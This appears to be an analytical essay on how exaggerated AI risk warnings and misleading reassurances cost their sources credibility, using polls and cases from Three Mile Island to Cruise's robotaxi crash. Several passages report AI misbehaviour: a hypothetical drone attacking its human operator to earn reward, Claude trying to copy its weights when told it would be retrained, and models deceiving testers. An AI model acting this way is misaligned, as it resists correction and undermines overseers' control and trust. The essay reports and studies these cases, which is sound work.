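Sandman says exaggerated warnings still reduce a source's credibility, but more slowly than exaggerated reassurances do. He adds that government officials lose more credibility than activists by exaggerating a danger, because people expect officials to be neutral and activists to argue for one side. He also says that overstating how certain a danger is seems to hurt trust more than overstating how bad it could be. By that rule, an advocate who wrongly says AI will kill everyone should lose more credibility than one who wrongly says it could, which matches the result of the Bayesian example.

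He also declines to recommend half-truths to any client, including activists, although he admits that they usually work for activists.

In *False Sense of Security* (2018), Sandman split what had seemed to be one rule into two. The alarming side of a dispute can get away with more exaggeration than the reassuring side, and "good guys" can get away with more than "bad guys". His example compares an oil company that promises its refinery won't pollute the neighbourhood with an anti-smoking activist who overstates how many years of life smokers lose. The two speakers differ in both what they say and how much people like them, so the example can't show which difference matters. It is harder to predict how much exaggeration a well-liked speaker can get away with when reassuring people, or a disliked one when alarming them.

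| | Exaggerates the danger | Exaggerates the safety |
|---|---|---|
| Source that people like | Anti-smoking activist: small loss | Health agency overselling a flu vaccine: unclear |
| Source that people distrust | AI developer overstating the risk of extinction: unclear | Oil company: large loss |

Sandman uses flu vaccine campaigns as an example of a well-liked source giving too much reassurance. He says the vaccine is usually less than 50% effective, and even less effective for the elderly, yet health campaigns tend to call it "safe and effective" without mentioning this. He thinks the campaigners may lose credibility when people find out, but he doesn't estimate how much. His two rules conflict when a developer exaggerates a danger, because exaggerated warnings get some tolerance but developers don't.

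*False Sense of Security* also lists what is harmed when a claim is exposed as misleading: the speaker, the speaker's organisation, the policies that organisation supports and the whole profession. Sandman adds that listeners often swing to the opposite extreme. Someone who learns that an advocate exaggerated a danger from AI might conclude that there is no danger, and that would be worse for the advocate than a bad poll.

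All of this comes from one consultant's long observation, without an experiment or a count of cases. The cases Sandman saw were not typical, because companies tend to hire someone like him when people are already angry with them. He will therefore have seen many reassurances that failed and few that held up. He would also have had little chance to see an official quietly stop reading an activist group's letters. The experiments in which false alarms reduced trust less than missed dangers point the same way, but they tested honest errors by people in charge of a hazard, whereas Sandman's claim is about exaggeration by both sides.

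### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. During the crisis, with several things going wrong, the utility that ran the plant said in a news release that the plant was "cooling according to design". Months later Sandman asked the utility's head of public relations how he could defend this. He replied that engineers design nuclear plants to keep cooling even after serious mistakes, so the statement was true. Sandman thinks the statement permanently damaged the company's credibility.

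The company certainly lost its place as the main source of technical information. Within days the White House had arranged for Harold Denton, an official of the federal nuclear regulator, to take over that role, and reporters went to him instead.

Three Mile Island is a useful case because the public suffered little physical harm. Little radiation escaped, and most studies have found no clear effect on residents' health. In the nuclear-plant experiment, missed dangers may have reduced trust so much partly because people were hurt. At Three Mile Island, people turned against a company whose reassurance had misled them, even though the accident had done them little physical harm. But the company had also just wrecked a reactor, which gave them another reason to distrust it.

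The regulator made the opposite error in the same week. Some of its staff feared that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor could explode, and the news spread before they worked out that there was too little oxygen for that. Denton was still widely trusted after the crisis, as Sandman would predict, although he also had the advantage of not having run the plant.

### General Motors and NBC

In November 1992 the American television network NBC reported that certain General Motors pickup trucks could catch fire when hit from the side, and showed one bursting into flames in a test crash. General Motors investigated and proved that the people running the test had strapped model-rocket engines to the truck to ensure it caught fire. The company sued NBC in February 1993. NBC apologised on air the next day, and the president of its news division resigned within weeks.

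Sandman says General Motors' response to NBC is the only case he can think of, in three decades, where a company really succeeded by accusing its critics of unethical behaviour. The public's tolerance evidently doesn't cover faked evidence. NBC's test was also much easier to expose than a slanted claim, because General Motors could show people the rockets.

The government kept investigating the trucks' safety after NBC's fake was exposed, so Sandman overstates the effect when he writes that the exposure more or less ended the controversy. In October 1994 the US transport secretary announced that the trucks had a safety defect and linked it to about 150 deaths. General Motors disputed this, and two months later the government dropped the case without a recall in return for about $51 million towards safety programmes. NBC may have been right about the trucks, but it still suffered for the fake,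 and the exposure gave General Motors a way to shift attention from fuel tanks to television ethics.

### L'Aquila

At L'Aquila in central Italy, an alarm and a reassurance about the same earthquake risk came within days of each other. After months of small tremors in the area, Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician but not a seismologist, began to warn of a large earthquake based on his radon gas measurements. In late March 2009 he predicted one near Sulmona, about 50 km away, and it didn't come. The authorities reported him to the police for spreading alarm and made him take his findings off the internet.

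On 31 March the government's expert commission on major risks met in L'Aquila, partly to calm people down. Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the national civil protection agency, told a television interviewer that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy. He agreed when the interviewer suggested people relax with a glass of wine. On 6 April an earthquake killed 309 people. Relatives of some of the dead said their families used to go outdoors after a tremor but had stayed in that night because of the reassurance.

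In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld that decision a year later.

The man who raised the alarm was reported to the police, while the man who gave the reassurance was convicted of manslaughter. This supports Sandman less strongly than it seems to, because it shows only how harshly people judge a reassurance after a disaster. Until 6 April, only Giuliani was in trouble, and the people giving the reassurance had caused it. Without the earthquake, he would probably have remained a local nuisance and nobody would remember the remark about wine. The courts were also applying a legal duty that officials have and laboratory technicians don't.

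The earthquake also helped Giuliani's reputation. An international commission of earthquake scientists later concluded that at least two of his predictions had been false alarms and found no evidence that he had given the authorities a valid prediction of the main earthquake. Even so, many people still regard him as the man who warned L'Aquila. An advocate with a poor method can evidently gain a reputation for foresight if roughly the right kind of disaster follows.

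The appeal rulings fit the idea that people are punished for confidence. The courts cleared the scientists, who had mostly said that nobody could predict or rule out a large earthquake, but upheld the conviction of De Bernardinis, who had told people there was nothing to worry about.

### Who starts with more trust?

If advocates get away with more, it may be because people trusted them more to begin with. Eiser and White report two British postal surveys, one about mobile phones and one about building on former industrial land, in which people rated their trust in various sources from 0 to 6. They rated scientists and doctors high and business and government low, with national government below local. Environmentalists and local activists appear to have ranked in between, though the paper discusses only the top and bottom of the ranking. People also put a lot of trust in friends and family,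 even though those in the mobile-phone survey thought their friends knew less about the risks than they did themselves. Eiser and White suspect that people were answering whether they trusted their friends in general.

The paper's summary of other research suggests a reason for this ranking. People trust sources that seem knowledgeable, open and concerned about public safety. Industry and politicians do worst on concern and honesty, which agrees with what Sandman says about altruism.

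A ranking can't show that people apply different standards, though. A company might score low because it has made more errors, or more serious ones, even if people judged each error as they would have judged an activist's. Sandman's claim is about how much trust a source loses from a given exaggeration, which none of these surveys measured.

Polls about AI show a similar ranking. In a survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) asked whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

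| Source | Share who trusted it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
| State and local government | 19% |
| AI companies | 15% |

Anthropic paid for this survey and its own industry came last, which is some reason to believe the result. But Anthropic asked about making decisions, and a person might believe a company's warning without wanting the company to make the decisions. The list also included no campaign groups.

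In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults, 43% said the rules that AI companies have proposed for their own industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% said they were mainly meant to protect the public. Another 15% thought the companies had both aims equally, and the rest didn't know. This is the suspicion that Sandman describes, applied to companies asking for regulation, which is closer to an alarm than a reassurance. It suggests that developers don't get much of the leeway that activists get when they warn about AI.

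In the same poll, 30% said they trusted the government more than Anthropic to determine whether a particular model was safe, and 14% trusted Anthropic more, but 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion. Most people may have no view of a developer for one event to change.

### Are AI safety organisations activists or experts?

Sandman's licence to exaggerate applies to people the public sees as campaigners. Many of the organisations that warn about AI also publish research, testify to legislators and employ scientists, and they want people to believe them for their expertise. If listeners see them as experts, they should face a standard closer to the one for officials, who lose more credibility when they exaggerate.

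Polling suggests that being seen as an expert helps win public trust. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked 2,000 American adults whom they trusted most for guidance on AI safety. The most trusted sources included international bodies and AI researchers at universities and non-profits. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which published the poll, reports that 69% chose researchers or international bodies and far fewer chose companies. The institute has an interest in this finding because it campaigns for limits on AI.

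"AI researchers at non-profits" would describe the staff of many AI safety organisations, but it is flattering, and people might have answered differently if the poll had said "groups campaigning against advanced AI". The answers show that a safety organisation can expect people to listen as long as they see it as a place where researchers work.

About one in five people in this poll trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. Among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects, the figure was 30%. Many of the people an advocate might expect to be most forgiving therefore seem to distrust everyone who talks about the subject, presumably including advocates.

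AI experts may also get less respect than experts in other fields. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* reports that Americans view AI science and scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general. Unlike climate scientists who warn about coal, AI researchers who warn about AI belong to the profession that builds what they are warning about.

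*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) studied the comments that people and organisations submitted to the US government about AI rules. Civil society groups cited every type of evidence at two to three times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. By this measure, the groups acted more like experts than the companies did. But more than half of all commenters cited their own work, so a long list of references doesn't prove that a group consulted anyone else. The study also notes that industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony, where it can make its case without citing sources.

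The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes groups recruiting online content creators to warn that AI could escape human control. At an event in Berkeley, California, people who usually made videos about romance novels or climate change got advice on how to tell their followers that AI could wipe out humanity. Sandman would expect the public to forgive some exaggeration in ordinary campaigning like this.

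The difficulty comes when one organisation both publishes research and campaigns. Suppose a safety institute publishes a careful paper on how an AI system behaved in a test, and a million people then hear in a video made with its support that the system tried to escape. Viewers might not mind learning that the video exaggerated. An official who had relied on the paper would have more reason to feel misled, and would probably question the paper as well. Tolerance for exaggeration seems to depend on the audience as much as on the speaker, and the officials who write the rules are among the least likely to accept it.

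An organisation also can't easily choose which standard applies to it. Anyone who says that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction is claiming expertise, because listeners must rely on the speaker's judgement. A group that says people should have a vote on whether companies build such systems isn't asking anyone to defer to it, so its main argument still holds if it turns out to have exaggerated a risk.

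### Experiments that change who is speaking

Sandman's claim would be easy to test on AI by giving people the same exaggeration from an advocate and from a company, then revealing that it was wrong. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this, though a few studies varied the source of a message about AI.

The best of them is by Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a short text saying AI helps the environment, a short text saying AI harms it, or nothing. Each text came from either a scientist or a news outlet. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to +100. People who read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5, and the table shows how far each text moved the rating.

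| Message | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The source made almost no difference. It significantly affected only one of the many outcomes Brodeur and colleagues measured, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. The content mattered much more, and the alarming text changed people's views more than the reassuring one. The alarming text also made people 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, while the reassuring text had no clear effect on that question. The difference may have more to do with the texts' scope than with alarm, because the reassuring one was mostly about energy use in buildings and the alarming one was about AI as a whole.

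The result is weak evidence against Sandman because participants had little reason to treat scientists and journalists differently. Both are outsiders with no obvious stake in the answer, and the news outlet was reporting what scientists had found. An oil company and an anti-smoking activist differ much more.

*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an April 2026 experiment in which 635 Chinese adults each looked for 40 seconds at a mock social media post describing a risk from AI. The post came from one of six sources: an AI system, scientists, the government, an AI company, traditional media or a popular science commentator. Participants rated how credible the information was, how much they feared AI and how far they trusted it. Researchers could use the data to test whether people believe a company that warns about its own product, which is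 one of the unclear cases in Sandman's scheme. Zhang has released the data without reporting results. The experiment included no campaign groups and no reassurances, so it can't compare the two sides of a dispute.

Engagious, a research consultancy, provides some less formal evidence in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In July 2026 it played groups of conservatives and liberals a script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about what they were hearing. Liberals found the script's argument fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

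For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that these groups found catastrophic risks plausible, whereas the July groups had tended to hear fearmongering. A rival script that made optimistic promises about health, food and the economy did badly, and participants didn't believe many of its claims.

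Engagious gives no figures, and it changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, so the improvement can't all be attributed to dropping the executives. But the result agrees with Brodeur and colleagues' finding that what people heard mattered more than who said it. It also means that an advocate who cites the Hugging Face break-in is relying on a story anyone can check. If the audience later learned that people had disabled some of the models' guardrails, and that the advocate had knowingly left this out, the advocate's credibility would depend on how much exaggeration the public forgives.

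## What has overclaiming AI incidents cost those who did it?

People who overclaimed about AI incidents seem to have suffered little for it, judging by the few cases that outsiders can check. A US Air Force officer took back one claim in 2023, and a business school took back another in 2025. In two other cases, the people accused of exaggerating have not accepted the charge, so these cases are disputed and may not be errors. A wider accusation, that people who warn about AI have collectively cried wolf, is harder to check but could harm advocates more.

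### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. In *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, Robinson and Bridgewater recounted a story from his talk. In the story, an AI-controlled drone in a simulated test had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, and a human made the final decision on each strike. Training had rewarded the drone for destroying the sites, so when the human's refusals got in the way, the drone attacked the human.

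No such test had taken place. Only a few hundred people attended the conference, by Robinson and Bridgewater's count, but newspapers around the world reported the story at the start of June. The Air Force denied running the simulation. On 2 June Hamilton told the Society that he had misspoken and had described a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that nobody would need to run the test to see that the outcome was plausible.

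Hamilton was right that the scenario was plausible, since AI researchers already had many examples of systems that earned their reward in ways their designers had not intended. But a thought experiment shows only that someone can imagine an outcome, and Hamilton's audience believed that a test had produced it. The story was therefore an overclaim, even though the danger it illustrated may be real.

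Hamilton admitted the mistake only after the story had spread, about ten days after the talk and within a day or so of the heaviest coverage. There is no public record of him losing rank, budget or access to officials because of the mistake.

### The 80% ransomware figure

In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues wrote in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of the paper's four authors were affiliated with the MIT Sloan School of Management, and two worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

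Siegel and colleagues got the figure by counting all attacks from groups they classed as users of AI, which made up 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks, or 80.83%. The attacks they list for eight groups add up to exactly 2,272, including 815 from a group called LockBit. So every LockBit attack counted towards the total, whether or not AI had any part in it.

The evidence that these groups used AI was also weak. For Akira, which had 314 attacks, Siegel and colleagues cite a web page whose title describes the group as "poised" to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, which is a forecast for the year after the attacks they were counting. They also describe WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered, although both were conventional malware from 2017 that spread through known flaws in Windows.

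Other people repeated the number for months. In September, Sivesind (2025) told readers of *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had powered the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". Then Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who responds to such attacks for a living, pointed out that companies investigating them still find the usual causes, such as stolen passwords and devices without security updates. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the spread of WannaCry, also mocked the research and its methods.

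MIT Sloan took the paper off its website in the autumn, more than six months after the paper's date. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* adds that the school announced a revised version. The correction didn't reach everyone who had seen the claim. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* notes that the same TechRadar journalist covered both the original figure and the withdrawal. The later article didn't mention the earlier one, which had no correction.

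The documented cost is lost credibility with security specialists. Beaumont wrote that MIT should be "deeply ashamed". Headlines about the withdrawal named MIT Sloan but not Safe Security, so the university, whose name had made the number believable, seems to have taken most of the blame. Safe Security had more to gain from the alarm, since it sells protection against such attacks. Neither is known to have lost grants or customers, or to have been sued.

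The paper exaggerated a real trend, and its withdrawal did not show that attackers weren't using AI. In November 2025, within weeks of the withdrawal, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool to attack roughly 30 organisations.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up, announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Anthropic runs a programme that invites outsiders to look for such weaknesses. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, explains that the agents got in through ordinary business software from other suppliers and did not break into Anthropic's AI models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had gained access, but accused the company of overstating what this meant for national security.

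| | Cathedral's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The agents found a way in within 12 hours | Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software |
| What they reached | Salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models | A limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but no customer conversations, source code or model weights |
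| Conduct | The researchers kept access to the minimum | They did not fully follow the programme's rules or disclose everything they did |
| Meaning | A wake-up call for American companies | Cathedral overstated the national-security implications |

Most of these statements can be true together. The agents could have failed elsewhere for days, then got in through the business software in less than 12 hours, which would make "under 12 hours" accurate but flattering. The argument about national security is a matter of judgement. A thief who copied an AI model's weights, the trained parameters that make it up, could run the model without its owner. Stolen salary data and internal messages are much less dangerous, but they could help a spy choose whom to approach.

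An outside expert gave Cathedral partial support. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) reports in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) that The Washington Post asked Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, to review Cathedral's draft report. Stamos concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem. He said it was a difficult problem that many companies share, but thought Anthropic could have handled it better.

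Both companies had reasons to slant their accounts. Anthropic would want customers to think the intrusion was minor. Cathedral sells cybersecurity, and *Four former DOGE staffers raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation* (Constantin, 2026) says it makes AI tools for attack and defence for the US military. A finding that a leading AI company was easy to break into is good advertising for such a business. Cathedral also builds AI agents, so it is as much a developer as an advocate.

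The accusation of exaggeration has not visibly hurt Cathedral, and its warning may even have improved its access. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an unnamed Trump administration official who reasoned that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, China might not be far behind. At least three federal agencies were already paying Cathedral for its work. But the dispute was only about six weeks old in early December, too soon to tell whether agencies will renew their contracts.

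An earlier dispute was over a social media post about an experiment reported in December 2024. Researchers had told Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that they were about to retrain it to obey harmful requests, and in some versions of the experiment it tried to copy its own weights elsewhere. AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, a popular account that campaigns on extinction risk, posted that Anthropic had caught Claude trying to steal its weights, and called this a sign that everyone might soon be dead.

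One of the researchers thought the post implied that the model had tried to escape outside a test, and tried to correct that impression. Someone else objected that the researcher had overstated the post's exaggeration, since the post had nearly quoted the researcher's own words, had linked to them and had never claimed the escape was outside a test. I think the critics were still right that the post was misleading, because a reader needs to know that researchers had set up the situation to see what the model would do.

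### Who paid?

| Case | Did anyone withdraw the claim? | Time until withdrawal | Documented cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone story, 2023 | Yes, Hamilton did | About 10 days | Brief embarrassment |
| Ransomware paper, 2025 | Yes, MIT Sloan did | More than six months | Belief among security specialists |
| Post about Claude's weights, 2024 | No, disputed | None | None known |
| Cathedral's report, 2026 | No, disputed | None | None known by December 2026 |

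Of the four credibility costs, only lost belief appears in these cases, and the evidence for it is what a few critics wrote. Nobody polled security specialists before and after the ransomware paper or asked Air Force staff whether they trusted Hamilton less. The critics' comments show whom people blamed, but not how much their trust fell or for how long.

NBC suffered far more for its faked truck fire. Part of the difference is that faking a test is worse than misdescribing one. NBC had also accused a particular company, which could afford investigators and lawyers. The drone story accused no manufacturer, and the ransomware paper accused criminal gangs, which would not sue for libel. Many overclaims about AI concern the technology in general, so no one has a strong reason to spend money disproving them.

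A company named in an overclaim can reply at once, as Anthropic did. This should make advocates more careful about naming companies, but it may also make them too cautious, because a company can call an accurate report exaggerated just as quickly.

### Have advocates cried wolf?

At a New York Times conference in December 2024, the newspaper's technology columnist Kevin Roose said AI safety advocates had "a crying wolf problem". He said companies kept releasing new systems without the world ending, and people were starting to discount the warnings. Another speaker, the investor Sarah Guo, said people had once thought trains and electricity would end the world too.

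Guo's comparison is weak. Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers had good reason to fear overhead electric wires, which killed people, but those were fears of injuries and local accidents. A supporter of AI safety looked for predictions that trains or electricity would destroy humanity and found none.

The same supporter then asked on Twitter for a specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had already proved false, and nobody supplied one. The accusers usually pointed to open letters calling for a pause or for regulation, which gave no date for a disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whom critics often accuse of alarmism, said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, a forecast that can't be proved wrong before 2043.

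This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many probably followed its author because they agreed about AI. A warning without a date also can't be proven false, so the shortage of falsified predictions may reflect the warnings' vagueness. The author did set a deadline for the movement as a whole, conceding that the charge would be fair if AI capable of overpowering humanity had not appeared within about ten years.

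A better complaint is about rules that some groups had proposed. In 2023 the Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, defined a category of models that could threaten human existence if their aims went badly wrong, starting at 10²³ calculations used in training. It wanted developers to stop work on such models, or withdraw them, if they could not show that the models were trustworthy. Meta had already released a model above that threshold, and no disaster followed.

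It can make sense to guard against something that probably won't happen, so proposing a rule is not the same as predicting harm. Still, a group that proposes a burdensome rule is telling officials that the danger justifies the burden. If the rule sets a limit that turns out to be far too low, an official who remembers it has some reason to discount the group's next proposal. Advocates could reduce this risk by stating, when they propose a rule, how likely they think the danger is.

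John Mueller, an academic critic of the warnings, points to the long history of failed predictions of doom. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called the existential threat possibly "overblown" for the time being in The Star's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023), but he had spent the previous months urging caution about how fast companies were adopting AI. Someone can therefore reject the extinction warnings without reassuring anybody about AI. Other critics accuse the industry of overclaiming. On Iowa PBS, for example, the computer scientist Cal Newport accused AI companies of "doom trolling".

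The search for failed predictions addresses only one of Roose's two claims, that advocates had raised false alarms. His other claim, that people were discounting their warnings, could be true even if the advocates had never been wrong. In the tornado and flood surveys, people's beliefs about false alarms often had little connection with the actual record, so an advocate can lose credibility because people vaguely remember someone predicting disaster.

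The public shows little sign of a general loss of concern about AI. In Gallup's 2026 poll, far more Americans thought AI did more harm than good than thought the opposite. But that poll measured views of AI, and people can worry about AI while distrusting the campaigners. Researchers could tell whether Roose was right only if they had asked the same people about the campaigners in, say, 2023 and 2026.

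### Does a premature alarm spoil later ones?

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Many people ridiculed the claim, and he lost public standing. Google dismissed him that July, citing breaches of its confidentiality rules rather than the error. *The Lemoine Effect*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the episode did more harm to the whole subject than to Lemoine.

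According to this argument, the most easily alarmed person is the first to raise each concern about AI, before the technology justifies it, and everyone else rightly dismisses it. By the time the technology improves and the danger becomes real, people have learned that the concern is silly. One person's false alarm would thus discredit someone else's correct warning, perhaps years later.

The supplement gives AI deception as an example of this. Several models have misled the researchers testing them, in small ways and without doing damage. Yudkowsky and Soares think such events would once have counted as warning signs, and that people have now grown used to them. The experiments in which people relaxed after hearing about a near miss make this plausible.

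For consciousness, however, the evidence points partly the other way. The supplement quotes Anthropic's 2025 instructions to Claude to treat its own consciousness as an open question. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as an example of AI companies suppressing their models' tendency to claim consciousness, but it is also a more serious answer than Lemoine got in 2022. In 2025 Anthropic also started a research programme on whether AI models might have interests that matter morally. If Lemoine's claim made the subject embarrassing, a major developer still took it up within three years. The embarrassment may have delayed others, and nobody can tell how much sooner they would have started without him.

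Research on apes offers a stronger example of lasting damage. In the 1960s and 1970s psychologists taught sign language to chimpanzees and reported remarkable results. One chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water" and "bird" near a swan, and some people took this as an invented name for it. In 1979 Herbert Terrace, who had run a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim, went back over the recordings and found that Nim had mostly copied or responded to the teachers' signs. He concluded that the animals had not learned language. Much of the funding and academic interest then disappeared.

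In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, compare that research with studies of AI "scheming", meaning an AI system covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. They think researchers in both fields attribute human traits too readily, rely too much on striking anecdotes and have too little theory about what would count as evidence. They recommend better experiments, including proper comparison conditions, and do not argue that scheming is impossible.

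The ape research shows that a whole field can lose money and standing because of what some of its members claimed. Terrace's reputation survived well, which fits the finding that people forgive errors more readily when the source admits them. But the comparison could overstate the danger to AI research. Chimpanzees were no better at grammar in 1989 than in 1979, so people had little reason to regain interest. AI models improve every year, and researchers can repeat an unconvincing experiment on a more capable one. If a premature claim about scheming later comes true, new evidence could revive the subject, though perhaps after a harmful delay.

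### When most forecasts were too low

By 2023, some people who took extinction risk seriously feared that their side had attracted attention too soon. One imagined a 2028 in which AI had brought plenty of benefits and some ordinary harms, and the experts and politicians who had warned of extinction looked foolish. If the real danger came later, leaders would be harder to persuade when their help mattered most. Others replied that AI would keep advancing so visibly that nobody would think the early warnings silly.

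Progress since then favours the reply. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly all groups had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

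| | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |

The second row is Todd's own mistake, and Todd had been more optimistic about AI than most. This openness is useful because readers can see that Todd didn't pick only other people's errors.

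Todd's scoring is evidence against the claim that AI was overhyped and would soon stall. It doesn't show that warnings of catastrophe were right, because Todd scored capabilities and revenue, and a model can solve hard mathematics and earn a lot of money without harming anyone. Most arguments for catastrophe assume that AI will become very powerful and that people will then fail to control it. Fast progress makes the first more likely. It may also leave less time to work on control, but how likely people are to fail is a separate question.

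An advocate who predicted both rapid progress and catastrophe should therefore gain credibility for the first prediction, while the second can't be judged yet. But listeners may not separate the two. Some will treat the accurate forecast about capabilities as proof of the danger, and others will notice only that the disaster hasn't happened. An advocate could help by publishing separate forecasts of what AI will be able to do and what harm it will cause.

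The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers an older, broader tournament. In 2022, 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other subjects. On 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. The typical AI expert in the tournament had given AI a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the typical superforecaster about 0.4%.

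The more worried group was not much less accurate on these questions, so the results don't support the charge of crying wolf. But the experts in the comparison included specialists in climate, nuclear weapons and disease, and their accuracy on short-term questions is weak evidence of who is right about extinction by 2100.

### Overclaims that leave no record

All the cases here are known because somebody objected. An exaggerated claim that nobody checks gets repeated for a while and then forgotten, and its author loses nothing. The known cases therefore make overclaiming look riskier than it is. Suppose people make 100 overclaims about AI, critics expose five of them, and two of those five hurt their authors. Anyone who studied only the exposed cases would conclude that 40% of overclaims hurt their authors, when the true figure is 2%.

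Some costs also go unrecorded, which has the opposite effect. An official who decides that a group exaggerates will probably just stop inviting it to meetings. A journalist may call someone else, and a foundation may turn down a grant application and give another reason. The group might never learn why. Advocates have most reason to fear losing access to officials, so the absence of documented cases offers little reassurance.

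Precise claims are also easier to expose. Beaumont could attack the ransomware paper because it gave a figure, a date range and a list of gangs, and the Air Force could deny the drone test because Hamilton had described a particular test. Someone who says that AI is already out of control gives critics much less to check. The known cases therefore come mostly from people who made checkable claims, and they provide very little evidence about what happens to advocates who exaggerate in general terms.

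## What have contradicted reassurances cost AI developers?

Cruise, a robotaxi company, suffered the largest documented loss from a misleading reassurance about AI. It gave regulators an incomplete account of a crash, and lost its permits, its chief executive and later its taxi business. OpenAI and xAI made doubtful assurances mainly to the public, and neither had trouble raising money afterwards.

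### Cruise's account of a crash

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise told reporters that its car had braked hard to reduce the impact. That was true but left out the dragging, and staff kept giving journalists the same account after they knew about it. Cruise employees met regulators the next day and, according to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), showed a video that ended when the car first stopped. The DMV heard about the dragging from another agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting.

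A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate gave a more favourable account. It found that employees had meant to play the whole video and rely on it to show what happened, but a bad internet connection had interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor judgement and a hostile attitude to regulators, and found no plan to deceive them. Even on this account, people at Cruise knew about the dragging, the most important fact about the crash, and didn't mention it. Cruise also left it out of a written report to the federal road safety regulator. This was a closed error, the kind that most reduced trust in plant managers in White and Eiser's experiment.

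The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later. Its chief executive resigned in November. In December the company dismissed nine other leaders and cut about a quarter of its staff, and it later faced penalties.

| Authority | Reason | Penalty |
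|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | Withholding information about the crash | $112,500 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million |
| Federal prosecutors | A false report meant to influence an investigation | $500,000 |

The three penalties add up to about $2.1 million, roughly 0.02% of the more than $10 billion General Motors had put into Cruise. The suspension did far more damage. All three penalties were for what Cruise told officials or failed to tell them, and none was for misleading reporters.

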